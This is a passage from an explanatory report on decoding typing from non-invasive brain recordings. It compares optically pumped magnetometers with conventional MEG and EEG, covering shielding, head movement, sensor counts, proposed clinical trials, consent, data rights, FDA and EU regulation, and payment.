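| Noise, per square root of a hertz | about 3 fT | about 15 fT |
| Highest usable frequency | 330 Hz or more | 135 Hz |
| Distance from the scalp | about 3 cm | under 1 cm |
| Working range | far wider than an OPM's | ±1.5 nT, or ±8 nT with feedback |
| Working temperature | −269 °C | about 120 °C |

Noise is given in fT/√Hz because random noise grows with the square root of the range of frequencies recorded. Over a range of 20 hertz, noise of 15 fT/√Hz amounts to 15 × √20, or about 67 fT. An OPM that measures only one or two directions has less noise because it doesn't have to divide its laser beam.

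The narrower band does not prevent typing, since v1 used nothing above 20 hertz. Low frequencies are more of a concern, because v1 kept signals down to 0.1 hertz, while the 15 fT figure applies from 3 hertz upwards and OPMs are noisier below that.

### What the sensor gains by sitting on the scalp

A conventional sensor has to stay behind the insulation of the helium tank, while an OPM can rest on the head. Suppose the active patch of cortex lies 2 centimetres below the scalp, the OPM's vapour cell 0.7 centimetres above it and the superconducting sensor 3 centimetres above it. The distances from the patch are then 2.7 and 5 centimetres. Because the field falls with the square of the distance,

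$$\frac{B_{\text{OPM}}}{B_{\text{SQUID}}} = \left(\frac{5}{2.7}\right)^2 \approx 3.4$$

A patch that produces 400 fT at the conventional sensor would produce about 1,370 fT at the OPM, or about 3.4 times as much. This estimate assumes a single small patch and ignores the currents that flow back through the surrounding tissue. The ratio falls to about 2 for a source 5 centimetres deep, so the hand area, which is near the surface, is among the areas that benefit most. The advantage is also larger for a patient with a small head, because the conventional scanner's rigid helmet holds its sensors further from the scalp.

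The OPM measures a field 3.4 times as strong as the conventional sensor does, but on the figures in the table it also has five times the sensor noise. Over a 20-hertz bandwidth, the signal would be about 20 times the noise in the OPM, compared with about 30 times in the conventional sensor.

Unrelated brain activity is usually a bigger problem than sensor noise, though, and moving the sensor closer to the brain amplifies that activity along with the finger signal. If unrelated activity contributed 100 fT at the conventional sensor, it would contribute roughly 340 fT at the OPM, and the finger signal would be about four times the total noise at both. By this estimate, an OPM at the same spot gives about as clear a signal as the conventional sensor.

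The main benefit of placing sensors closer to the brain is probably finer spatial detail. When a patch of current runs parallel to the scalp, its field leaves the head on one side of the patch and re-enters on the other. The two points where the field is strongest are √2 times as far apart as the sensor is from the patch, or 7.1 centimetres for the conventional sensors and 3.8 for the OPMs. If the areas for two neighbouring fingers are 1 centimetre apart, switching fingers moves the pattern by 14% of that distance in the conventional scanner and by 26% in the OPM helmet. The larger shift should help typing decoders, which confuse neighbouring keys. Schofield and colleagues cite theoretical studies that also predict better spatial resolution. But a helmet can pick up the finer pattern only if it has enough sensors over the motor cortex.

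### Why a wearable helmet still needs a heavy room

The helmet is wearable, and its electronics are becoming wearable too. Schofield and colleagues' older system had a rack weighing about 240 kilograms outside the shielded room, connected to the helmet by 14 kilograms of cable. Their new version fits into a 1.8-kilogram backpack with one power cable and one network cable. They scanned two healthy men six times with each system. The brain responses from the two systems correlated above 0.7 for each man and above 0.9 when averaged over both men, so the smaller electronics changed the measured responses little. They also moved the new system between two laboratories.

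They made the comparison inside a room with four layers of mu-metal and one of copper. Without such a room, the Earth's field of about 50,000 nT would push an ordinary OPM far beyond its working range. Coils inside the sensor can cancel a steady field, but as soon as the head turns, the field along the sensor changes. In a background field $B_0$, a turn through an angle $\theta$ changes it by up to

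$$\Delta B = B_0 \sin\theta$$

The table applies this to four background fields. Wittevrongel, Holmes and colleagues (2021) give the 30 nT case as an example in *Practical real-time MEG-based neural interfacing with optically pumped magnetometers*, and they measured the last two fields in their room in Nottingham.

| Background | Change when the head turns 1° | Turn that exceeds the ±1.5 nT range |
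|---|---|---|
| Earth's field, 50,000 nT | 870 nT | 0.002° |
| Shielded room with 30 nT left | 0.5 nT | 3° |
| Room built for OPMs, 1.5 nT | 0.026 nT | none |
| The same room with cancelling coils, 0.5 nT | 0.009 nT | none |

Reaching the level in the last row takes several steps. The mu-metal walls retain some magnetism, so coils in the walls demagnetise them before a session. In the Nottingham room, this left a field of about 1.5 nT. The participant then sat between two flat panels of coils, each 1.6 metres square. Sensors behind the participant measured the remaining field, and the coils generated an opposing one. The coils controlled the field within a cube 40 centimetres wide, about enough for a head and a little movement. Schofield and colleagues instead set their coil currents beforehand, using field measurements from earlier sessions, which typically reduces the field around the head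 from about 3 nT to 0.7 nT.

Head movement still affects the measurements of an OPM that stays within its range. Even in a background field of 0.5 nT, turning the head by one degree adds up to 8,700 fT, about six times the finger signal in the earlier example. A turn of a tenth of a degree adds about 870 fT, more than half the finger signal.

A paralysed patient moves less than a healthy volunteer, but a ventilator could rock the head by that much with every breath. The disturbance would occur at around 0.25 hertz, where OPMs are also noisiest. An OPM helmet moves with the head, so it stays in the same position relative to the brain, unlike a conventional helmet, but it also moves through whatever magnetic field is left in the room, which disturbs the recording.

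Software can remove part of the disturbance. Because the leftover field is nearly the same all over the head, turning the head produces a simple pattern across the whole helmet. This pattern differs from the field of a nearby patch of cortex, so a program can subtract it. *Optimizing magnetometers arrays and analysis pipelines for multivariate pattern analysis* (Bezsudnova, Quinn and Jensen) recommends this method, called homogeneous field correction, for decoding. On a conventional scanner's magnetometers, it gave significantly better classification than the scanner's usual noise filter, which removed interference well but added random noise. A decoder moved from one kind of helmet to the other may therefore need different noise-removal software.

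The shielded room in Stanford University's new OPM laboratory weighs 13,000 pounds (5.9 tonnes), according to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *A brain-imaging ‘Goldilocks’* (2026). The system is the first of its kind on the US West Coast. Researchers across the university share it, and at least six Stanford programmes and departments helped pay for it. Schofield and colleagues write that OPM systems are becoming cheaper to buy and run than conventional ones. A hospital would save on helium but would still have to buy a shielded room.

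### Lighter rooms and recordings in the open

Engineers can reduce the weight by using less metal and relying more on coils. In 2022, Niall Holmes and colleagues at Nottingham described such a room, which weighed 30% less than a standard room for OPMs and was 40–60% smaller on the outside. Simple rectangular coils on its walls reduced the field over the central cubic metre to about 0.67 nT, close to what the heavier rooms achieve. However, a room like Stanford's would still weigh more than four tonnes after a 30% reduction. Coils can also only cancel disturbances that can be tracked, which is easier for a slowly passing lorry than for the rapidly changing field of a lift motor.

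Better feedback inside the sensors would help too. In the backpack system, each sensor's own coils keep the field at the vapour close to zero, which extends the range from ±1.5 to ±8 nT. Schofield and colleagues tested this with a device that imitates the brain's magnetic field, and the sensors kept working in backgrounds of up to 8 nT. Some designs with coils in every cluster of sensors can compensate for slow changes of more than 200 nT, which is still only 0.4% of the Earth's field.

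Recording without a shielded room requires a different kind of OPM, one that works in the Earth's field rather than near zero field. It measures how fast the atoms' magnetic axes rotate, which is proportional to the field's strength. For rubidium-87, the most common magnetic sensor atom, the rate is about 350,000 turns a second in the Earth's field. A brain signal of 400 fT changes the rate by less than one part in 100 million. Traffic and power lines change it far more, so engineers use two sensors a few centimetres apart and record the difference.

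In 2020, Mark Limes and colleagues detected magnetic signals from the brain outdoors, using two magnetic sensors placed 3 centimetres apart and powered by a laptop. The noise in the difference between the two readings was 16 fT/cm/√Hz, or 48 fT/√Hz over the 3 centimetres. For two of Schofield and colleagues' sensors in a shielded room, it would be about 21 fT/√Hz (15 × √2), less than half as much. Subtracting one reading from the other also removes part of the brain's signal, and sensors of this type measure only the component of that signal along the Earth's field. The experiment shows that recording brain signals without shielding is physically possible. Decoding typing is much harder, because the decoder has to recognise a single attempt at one key, using sensors over the brain's whole hand area, while the patient's bed, ventilator and visitors disturb the field.

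### Whether half the sensors are enough

The v2 researchers also tested their decoder with fewer sensors. According to an article in The Decoder, it performed nearly as well with half the sensors, but the article does not say how many points the error rate rose.

The result is plausible, because a conventional scanner has more sensors than it needs for most purposes. The 306 sensors of a Triux scanner sit 3 centimetres from the head, where the fields of different patches of cortex have already spread and blended, so neighbouring sensors measure nearly the same signal. According to Bezsudnova and colleagues, the scanner's usual noise filter reduces the 306 signals to about 65 independent ones. Half of the sensors, 153, would still be more than twice the number of independent signals.

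Bezsudnova and colleagues also measured how few sensors an easier task needs. They recorded 31 people looking at pictures of 48 objects and trained a classifier to tell big objects from small ones, still from moving ones and natural from man-made ones. They used only the 102 magnetometers and repeated the analysis with evenly spread subsets, starting from seven. Accuracy stopped improving at about 30 sensors. But each choice had only two options, and they averaged several viewings of the same picture to reduce noise. A typing decoder has to choose among nearly 30 keys from a single press, so it probably depends on finer differences between sensors.

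Removing sensors from a conventional scanner only partly simulates an OPM helmet. The remaining sensors are still 3 centimetres from the scalp, so the test leaves out the main advantage of OPMs, which is that they sit closer. It also leaves out their extra noise and the interference caused by moving the helmet. Two-thirds of a Triux scanner's sensors are gradiometers, which largely cancel interference from distant sources, whereas Bezsudnova and colleagues note that current OPM systems contain only magnetometers. The field pattern is also sharper close to the scalp, so measurements from neighbouring OPMs overlap less, and removing half of them could remove more information than removing half of a scanner's sensors.

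Channel counts can mislead too, because one location can supply several channels. The helmet in the backpack system has 192 channels, compared with 306 in the Triux, but they come from 64 sensors that each measure the field in three directions. The helmet therefore measures the field at 64 places, compared with 102 in the Triux.

A more informative simulation would start from the v1 recordings that BCBL has released. Researchers could keep only the magnetometer data, add random noise at the OPM level and slow disturbances as large as those from head movement, then retrain v1 and measure the character error rate (CER). The result would be pessimistic because the simulation would omit the benefit of OPMs sitting closer to the head. If the CER rose only slightly, that would be good evidence that an OPM's weaknesses are tolerable for typing.

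If half the sensors are enough, a helmet for patients might cover only the top and sides of the head, over the motor cortex. This would be more comfortable for someone who lies on their back all day, because each OPM in the 2021 study is 2.4 centimetres tall and a patient could not rest their head on them for long. The helmet could also leave room for a headrest, unlike a conventional one.

### What people have done with OPM interfaces

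Wittevrongel and colleagues tested whether OPMs could drive a live brain–computer interface. They showed three healthy people a grid of nine squares, each flickering at its own rate or with its own timing. When a person looks at a square, activity in the visual cortex at the back of the head oscillates in step with the flicker, and a computer identifies the square whose flicker matches the recording.

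For calibration, each person looked at cued squares 72 times for four seconds each, a total of about five minutes of flicker. They then spelled five given words, with two seconds of flicker for each selection. One person made three wrong selections out of 43 and corrected them all with a backspace square. The other two made 38 selections each without an error. The average accuracy was 97.7%, and a later analysis indicated that 0.75 seconds of flicker would have been enough.

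This speller produced real-time output from wearable magnetic sensors, which Brain2Qwerty has not done, but the task was far easier than typing. The computer had only nine options, and the letters on the squares were the ones the next word required. To spell freely with nine squares, a person could make two selections per letter, one for a group and one for the letter within it. With an extra second per selection to move the eyes, each letter would take six seconds, which is about two words a minute. Both selections would be right about 95% of the time (0.977²). An eye tracker is faster and, like this speller, works only for people who can direct their gaze.

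The study also compared Wittevrongel and colleagues' OPMs with EEG in one man, who looked at one of nine crosses while each briefly expanded in turn. With the best single sensor for each method, the classifier identified the cross he was looking at 95.6% of the time for EEG and 68.0% for OPMs. Combining two OPMs into a gradiometer raised the OPM figure to 81.3%. With several selected sensors per method, every method exceeded 70% after one round of expansions. The comparison is weak evidence against OPMs because it tested one person on two occasions and used a classifier designed for EEG.

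When the same man watched flicker at 25 to 29 hertz, the signal was almost equally clear in the best OPM and the best EEG electrode. At 8 to 12 hertz, its clarity was 2.15 with the OPM and 3.51 with EEG. The researchers suggest that part of the difference comes from small head movements and the OPM's higher noise at low frequencies. Version 1 relied entirely on frequencies up to 20 hertz, so OPMs may be weakest at the frequencies typing decoders use.

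Some evidence suggests that OPMs can detect finger movement. Schofield and colleagues asked their two volunteers to press a button with the right index finger whenever a cartoon character appeared, 25 times in each session. Both OPM systems located the accompanying change in the brain's rhythms in similar places. That change can show that a finger moved, but a decoder for typing must also identify, from a single movement, which finger moved and which key it was reaching for.

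In the most useful next study, a few of the people who typed for v2 would type the same sentences again in an OPM helmet, on another day and in the same shielded room if it can accommodate both systems. Training the encoder separately on each set of recordings, with equal numbers of sentences, would show whether having the sensors closer to the head makes up for their extra noise. Training it on the old recordings and testing it on the new ones would show whether the 90 hours already collected are of any use for OPMs.

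### EEG as the portable alternative

EEG is already portable. Its electrodes work in the Earth's magnetic field, the amplifier can run on a battery, and a caregiver can fit a cap at the bedside. The electrodes are inconvenient because they must be in contact with the skin. Wittevrongel and colleagues used 128 electrodes, each with conductive gel that someone has to apply beforehand and wash out afterwards, whereas OPMs need no gel.

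EEG is convenient, but its signal is too blurred for typing. In v1, EEG got about twice as many letters wrong as MEG did. Wittevrongel and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to separate nearby sources, such as individual finger movements, with scalp EEG. More data or a better decoder might improve the result but could not restore detail that the skull has blurred out.

EEG does much better on tasks that produce a large response at a known time or frequency, such as watching a flashing letter or a flickering square. The 2021 comparison suggests that EEG can detect such responses at least as well as OPMs, so people who can control their gaze may have little to gain from a magnetic version of the spellers that use these responses.

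For people who cannot, an EEG cap could still detect yes-or-no answers if they tried to move the left hand for "yes" and the right hand for "no". The simple classifier in v1 told the two hands apart 64% of the time with EEG and 74% with MEG. If a patient's attempts were as easy to classify as the healthy typists' keystrokes, and errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 33 attempts to be right 95% of the time with EEG, and about 11 with MEG. At one attempt every 5.5 seconds, each answer would take three minutes with EEG and one minute with MEG. Three minutes is a long time for one answer, but the patient could use the EEG cap in bed and have it available every day.

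### What would fit in a clinic, a care home and a private home

A large hospital could install an OPM system today, much as Stanford did. It would need a shielded room, coils and trained staff, but not helium. Until a regulator clears the system for this purpose, patients would use it as research participants. A hospital with a conventional scanner may be able to put an OPM helmet in the same room, but it may need extra coils, because the background field in a room that suits superconducting sensors may still be too strong for OPMs. For a first trial of typing, the conventional scanner is the safer choice, because v2 worked on one.

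A care home is a harder case. A room as heavy as Stanford's, standing on 9 square metres of floor, would load it with about 650 kilograms per square metre, while floors in homes are usually designed for about 200. The room would therefore have to stand on concrete at ground level, and it would also have to be away from the lift and the car park. Several residents could share the room and its cost, and each would need only a short transfer on a non-magnetic trolley instead of a journey to a hospital. But someone would have to demagnetise the room, check the sensors and run the decoder for every session. Until researchers have decoded typing from OPM recordings in a hospital, a care home that bought this equipment would be paying for an experiment.

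For a private home, the practical options are an eye tracker, a letter board and an EEG speller. The OPM helmet and its backpack would fit in a home, but the shielded room would not. Even the lightweight room described earlier is too tall for most bedrooms. Unshielded OPMs would remove this obstacle, which makes them the development that matters most to anyone who hopes to type by brain signal at home without surgery, but recordings made with them so far fall far short of what is needed to decode a sentence.

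## Running trials, winning approval and paying for the device

Nobody has yet offered to sponsor the trials needed to turn Brain2Qwerty into a communication aid. In June, Meta described a $5 million fund for open datasets but announced no patient trial or product. BCBL does not appear to have announced either. The v2 team does have a clinical partner, the Adolphe de Rothschild Foundation Hospital, which *Text Without Typing* lists among its institutions. A hospital with a scanner could also start work without Meta, because the training code is public.

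### Four trials and when to stop them

A sponsor should decide in advance which results would end the programme. The error rate in v2 kept falling as data was added, up to the full dataset, so after any disappointing result someone could plausibly ask for another hundred hours of recordings.

The main outcome for a live system should be the rate of correct messages:

$$R = \frac{\text{messages sent as the patient intended}}{\text{total minutes, including recalibration and failed attempts}}$$

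A patient who spends ten minutes of an hour recalibrating and then gets 12 messages across in the rest has a rate of 0.2 messages a minute. Leaving out the recalibration time would raise the rate to 0.24.

Researchers also need to know how much the brain signal contributes. They can subtract the decoder's word error rate (WER) from that of the language model alone. In the patient-request benchmark, the difference was 37 points with five recordings of each word and eight points with one. The comparison has to be fair, so *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* tested the language model without MEG but with the same limits on vocabulary and length as the full decoder. Without those limits, the language model would have done worse, and the brain signal would have seemed more useful than it was.

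This baseline matters most when the signal is weak. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG*, Maghsoudi, Kankanala and colleagues (2026) compared recordings of people listening to speech and imagining it. The language model improved decoding more for imagined speech, which was decoded best when the model had more weight. Decoding paralysed patients' attempted typing could likewise depend more on the language model.

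The numbers in this table are our suggestions.

| Trial | Participants | Main outcome | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging study | 20 healthy typists, mostly over 50 | WER in live typing, compared with the language model alone | The brain signal improves WER by less than 10 points |
| First patients | 6, in an existing scanner | Character error rate (CER) on a new day, without the language model | CER is above 40% in all six |
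| Repeated live use | 8, with 24 sessions each | Correct messages per minute | More than 10% of accepted messages are wrong |
| Comparison | 10 to 34 | Correct messages per minute and per week, compared with the present aid | Patients communicate no better and do not prefer the decoder |

The bridging study should recruit older people because ALS and stroke mostly affect people past middle age. Dolan reports that the v1 volunteers had an average age of about 32 and that 77% were women. Participants would type live with feedback, and some would repeat the task with an anaesthetised arm, as described earlier. The ten-point figure is a judgement, set slightly above the result from one recording per word in the patient-request benchmark.

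The first six patients would be people with spinal cord injuries who had passed the left-or-right screening. At a character error rate (CER) of 40%, a short sentence already takes about 165 attempted keystrokes, even with a delete key. Six failures in a row would occur only 5% of the time (0.6⁶) if the method worked for 40% of such patients, but 26% of the time if it worked for 20%, so stopping after six failures might discard a method that helps a minority. A success would justify repeating the trial in people with brainstem strokes.

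In the third trial, patients would come twice a week for 12 weeks. Hospital staff should run the later sessions without a researcher present, since a system that needs an engineer is of little use as a daily aid. Caregivers would record the time they spent on travel and lifting, and complete a questionnaire such as the Zarit Burden Interview before and after the trial. Researchers would count wrong messages using questions with sealed answers, as in the authorship test. It takes 59 correct messages in a row to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% are wrong (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Eight patients would complete 192 sessions in total. Even if no patient had a serious breathing problem or pressure injury, the true risk could still be as high as 1.6% per session.

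The last trial would compare the decoder with whatever each patient uses now. Patients would alternate between the two in two-week blocks, in random order, and keep their usual aid for emergencies throughout. Whoever scored the messages would not know which aid had produced them.

Speed alone would be a misleading measure of benefit. Suppose a patient writes two words a minute on a letter board for two hours a day, or 1,680 words a week. With a decoder that produces six correct words a minute, but is available only for one hour a week in the scanner, the same patient would write 360 words, about a fifth as many, despite writing three times as fast. The patient might still prefer the decoder for a private conversation, so investigators should ask patients about their preferences.

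A trial with ten patients would have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit as large as the standard deviation of the benefit between patients. To have the same chance of detecting a benefit half that size, the trial would need 34 patients, which is two-thirds of the number in Norway's locked-in registry, so it would probably have to recruit in several countries.

### Consent from someone who can barely answer

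Researchers must never use the experimental decoder to obtain consent, because the trial is testing whether its messages come from the patient. A patient with reliable eye movements can consent by blinking. EU device law allows people who cannot write to consent by other means in front of an impartial witness.

The witness needs evidence that the patient has understood. After explaining the study, a clinician from outside the research team could ask 12 yes-or-no questions about it. The right answer to half of them should be "no", so that a patient who always signals "yes" would fail. A person answering at random would get ten or more right about 2% of the time. A person who understood everything, and whose signals the clinician read correctly 95% of the time, would get ten or more right 98% of the time. The clinician should repeat the questions on another day and agree with the patient on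 a signal for stopping, which everyone in the room must know.

People with ALS can say early on whether they would want to continue in a trial once they can no longer answer. For someone already in a complete locked-in state, a legal representative would have to decide. EU law then requires, among other conditions, scientific grounds for expecting a direct benefit to the patient that outweighs the risks. The first trials could hardly meet that condition, which is another reason to leave these patients until later.

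In a successful trial, a patient may gain a way to talk for 12 weeks and then lose it. The sponsor should also state in the consent form whether it will pay for continued access after the trial, and for how long.

### Who controls the recordings

American and European law regulate who may use brain recordings but generally do not treat them as the patient's property. In the United States, the federal health privacy law (HIPAA) binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not a technology company that collects recordings directly from volunteers. California and Colorado added neural data to their consumer privacy laws in 2024. California's law exempts data from clinical trials that follow recognised research rules, so a trial participant there would depend mainly on those rules and the consent form for protection.

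In the EU, a patient's recordings would normally count as health data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company needs explicit consent or another specific legal basis to use them. Patients can ask for a copy or for deletion, although research exemptions may limit deletion. Chile has gone further, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete the brain data of a former senator, Guido Girardi.

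A decoder keeps what it learned from a participant's recordings even after they are deleted. If one of the nine v2 participants withdrew, Meta could leave out that person's language-model adapter and average the others again. But the encoder learned from all nine participants' recordings together, so Meta would have to retrain it. A trial's consent form should state whether the sponsor would make these changes if a participant withdrew.

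Releasing data openly is riskier for patients than for healthy volunteers. BCBL could publish the v1 recordings of 35 typists with little chance that a reader would recognise anyone, but a locked-in patient's age, diagnosis and hospital might be enough to identify them. The decoded text also needs protection because it may include private conversations.

### What American clearance covers

In May 2024 the FDA cleared the Triux Neo, the scanner model at BCBL, to record brain activity that trained physicians may interpret to help locate its source. The cleared uses are mapping the brain areas for movement and the senses, finding epileptic activity and helping to plan surgery. Its manufacturer, Megin, obtained clearance through the 510(k) route by showing that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Triux Neo had the same indications as its predecessor.

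Other MEG scanners have similar uses. The FDA's definition of the category covers information about the location of active nerve tissue (RegDataLab, *OLY — Magnetoencephalograph Class II*). According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Neuroimaging System Receives FDA Clearance*, the Orion LifeSpan scanner is cleared for epilepsy and mapping before surgery.

A decoder has a different purpose from the scanner, because it would produce words that a nurse might act on without a physician interpreting the signals first. Megin's tests showed that its scanner could locate an artificial source to within 5 millimetres, but that is not evidence that a decoded sentence is correct. Connecting a decoder may be technically simple, since the scanner has a software interface through which other programs can collect data, but the decoder would still need its own authorisation.

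No OPM system appears to have clearance in the United States or Europe. Innolitics' *OLY · Magnetoencephalograph* lists six American clearances from 1986 to 2020, none for an OPM system. The list omits scanners filed mainly under a related code, such as the Triux Neo. The manufacturer MAG4Health states that its OPM system has no medical approval anywhere. According to Wellcome's *OPM-MEG*, the British developers Matt Brookes and Gareth Barnes hope to get clinical approval for their system in 2027.

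China is ahead on this. A review by Beijing's device evaluation centre (北京市医疗器械技术审评中心), *境内第二类医疗器械注册技术审评报告*, accepted the safety and performance of an OPM system in which the patient lies on a moving bed with a shielding cylinder. In a randomised crossover trial with 100 participants, the system's signal-to-noise ratio was no worse than the comparison device's by more than an agreed margin. A second review, by 北京市医疗器械审评检查中心, reached a similar conclusion about another company's system. Both systems are for recording responses to stimuli such as sights and sounds, as a reference for diagnosis, and neither trial tested communication.

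The United States has a category for communication aids, "powered communication systems", and most devices in it need no FDA review before sale. The exemption excludes devices based on fundamentally different technology, so it probably would not cover a brain decoder. The likely route is De Novo, which Ynetnews' *Israeli startup QuantalX wins FDA clearance for first-of-its-kind brain function assessment system* describes as the pathway for new devices with no equivalent on the market. IpsiHand, an EEG headset that helps people exercise a weak hand after a stroke, received De Novo authorisation in 2021 and is a closer precedent than QuantalX's device.

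A successful De Novo application also creates a category that later devices can cite under the easier 510(k) route. The first company would therefore pay for trials that make approval cheaper for its competitors, which is a deterrent when there are so few potential users.

### Approving a decoder that keeps changing

A typing decoder would keep changing. Staff would recalibrate it for each patient, and engineers would improve the encoder and soon replace Qwen3-4B with a newer language model. The FDA requires manufacturers to review and document design changes even when the changes do not require a new application.

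Since December 2022, US law has also let manufacturers submit a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without asking the agency again.

Daily recalibration would suit such a plan, because the procedure stays the same and the manufacturer can set limits on acceptable error. Replacing the language model is harder to cover. Suppose a new model lowers the decoder's WER from 39% to 35%, while the WER of the language model alone falls from 74% to 60%. The text has improved, but the brain signal's contribution has shrunk from 35 points to 25. A plan that required only a lower WER would allow this update, so the plan should also require the manufacturer to repeat the test of the language model alone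 and the authorship checks.

### European device law and the AI Act

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers devices that compensate for a disability, so a decoder for paralysed patients would need a CE mark. Companies have recently obtained CE marks for related products. NR Times' *CergenX secures CE mark for newborn brain technology* (2026) reports one for an AI-supported EEG system that gives clinicians information about newborns' brain activity. MedIndexer's *Science Corporation begins European rollout of Prima system* (2026) reports another for Prima, which it calls a brain–computer interface, although the device is a retinal implant for restoring sight.

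The decoder's risk class is less clear. Software that informs decisions about treatment belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent body has to assess it. Other software can fall into class I, where the manufacturer mostly certifies its own product. A company might claim class I for a conversation aid, but patients would surely want to use it to discuss treatment with their doctors.

The class also determines whether the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, because AI in a medical device generally counts as high-risk only if the device needs independent assessment. These duties include risk management, record keeping and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them for medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to exempt medical devices from most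 direct duties under the Act, so developers cannot yet be sure which duties will apply in 2028.

EU law also lets a hospital make and use its own device without a CE mark if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital must follow certain safety rules and cannot pass the device to another organisation. A hospital with a scanner could offer typing sessions this way long before any company had a product.

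### How far implants have got

Companies developing implants have started the trials that a magnetic aid still lacks, although no regulator appears to have approved an implant for communication. In November 2026 the FDA allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, which the company calls the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain–computer interface in the United States. A pivotal trial is meant to supply the main evidence for approval. LINK is for people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The FDA has approved the trial, not the implant (Silverman, *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people. It has not said how many people LINK will enrol or how long the trial will last.

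Paradromics is at an earlier stage, testing a speech implant in a feasibility study at three American centres. In August 2026 the FDA let participants connect their own phones and computers without separate approval for each model, according to *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026). In October it let the company recruit people who live more than four hours' drive from the centres. The typing implant from Mass General Brigham and Brown University is also still investigational.

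An MEG trial should be easier to start than a trial of a brain implant. In the United States, the FDA must approve studies of devices that pose a significant risk, including brain implants. For a low-risk device, approval from an ethics board is usually enough. MEG recording itself would probably count as low-risk, but a board might judge the risk to be higher in a study where doctors could act on decoded messages.

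The first commercial approval of a brain-computer interface was for hand movement. In March 2026 China's national regulator approved NEO, an implant from Neuracle Technology whose electrodes lie outside the brain's tough outer membrane. Eligible patients are people aged 18 to 60 who cannot grasp because of a spinal cord injury in the neck (Gong, 2026, *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*). The implant detects the intention to move and drives an air-powered glove.

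Fudan University's *World's First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that grasping improved in all 32 trial patients, but with so few patients the true success rate could still be as low as 89%. One patient trained for at least six hours a day, so the training may account for part of the gain. Controlling a glove requires recognising far fewer intentions than typing does. Approval for grasping would not cover typing, even with the same electrodes.

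### Who would pay

Approval does not guarantee that anyone will pay. Surgeons implanted the first NEO after approval on 13 July, but Fudan University's *World's First* (2026) still lists better payment arrangements among the conditions for wider use. China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026) reports that Neuracle wants to reduce manufacturing costs so that patients can afford the device.

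In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer for older and many disabled people, pays for speech-generating devices and the eye trackers that control them. A speech-language pathologist with no financial tie to the supplier must first assess the patient. The pathologist's report must show that the patient cannot meet daily communication needs by speaking or other natural means, and explain why the device suits them. Private insurers often ask for similar evidence. In England, the National Health Service funds specialised communication aids through regional centres.

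Medicare covers communication aids as durable medical equipment, which must be suitable for use at home, so a scanner-based decoder would not qualify however well it worked. American insurers pay for some MEG scans, and Nicholas reports in *US FDA approves Compumedics' MEG neuroimaging technology enabling insurers to be billed* that clearance opened the way to billing for the Orion scanner. But those payments are for diagnosis, not for scans that let a patient hold a weekly conversation.

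Public health systems also compare cost with benefit, often by calculating the cost of adding one year of life in full health. NICE, which assesses treatments for England, accepts roughly €35,000 per added year for many treatments. At €35,000, an aid costing €26,000 a year would have to improve the patient's quality of life by 0.74 on a scale from 0 (equivalent to death) to 1 (full health). One hour of conversation a week is unlikely to do that, so research grants or charities would probably have to pay for scanner sessions. Insurers would be much more likely to pay for a wearable system that works at home.
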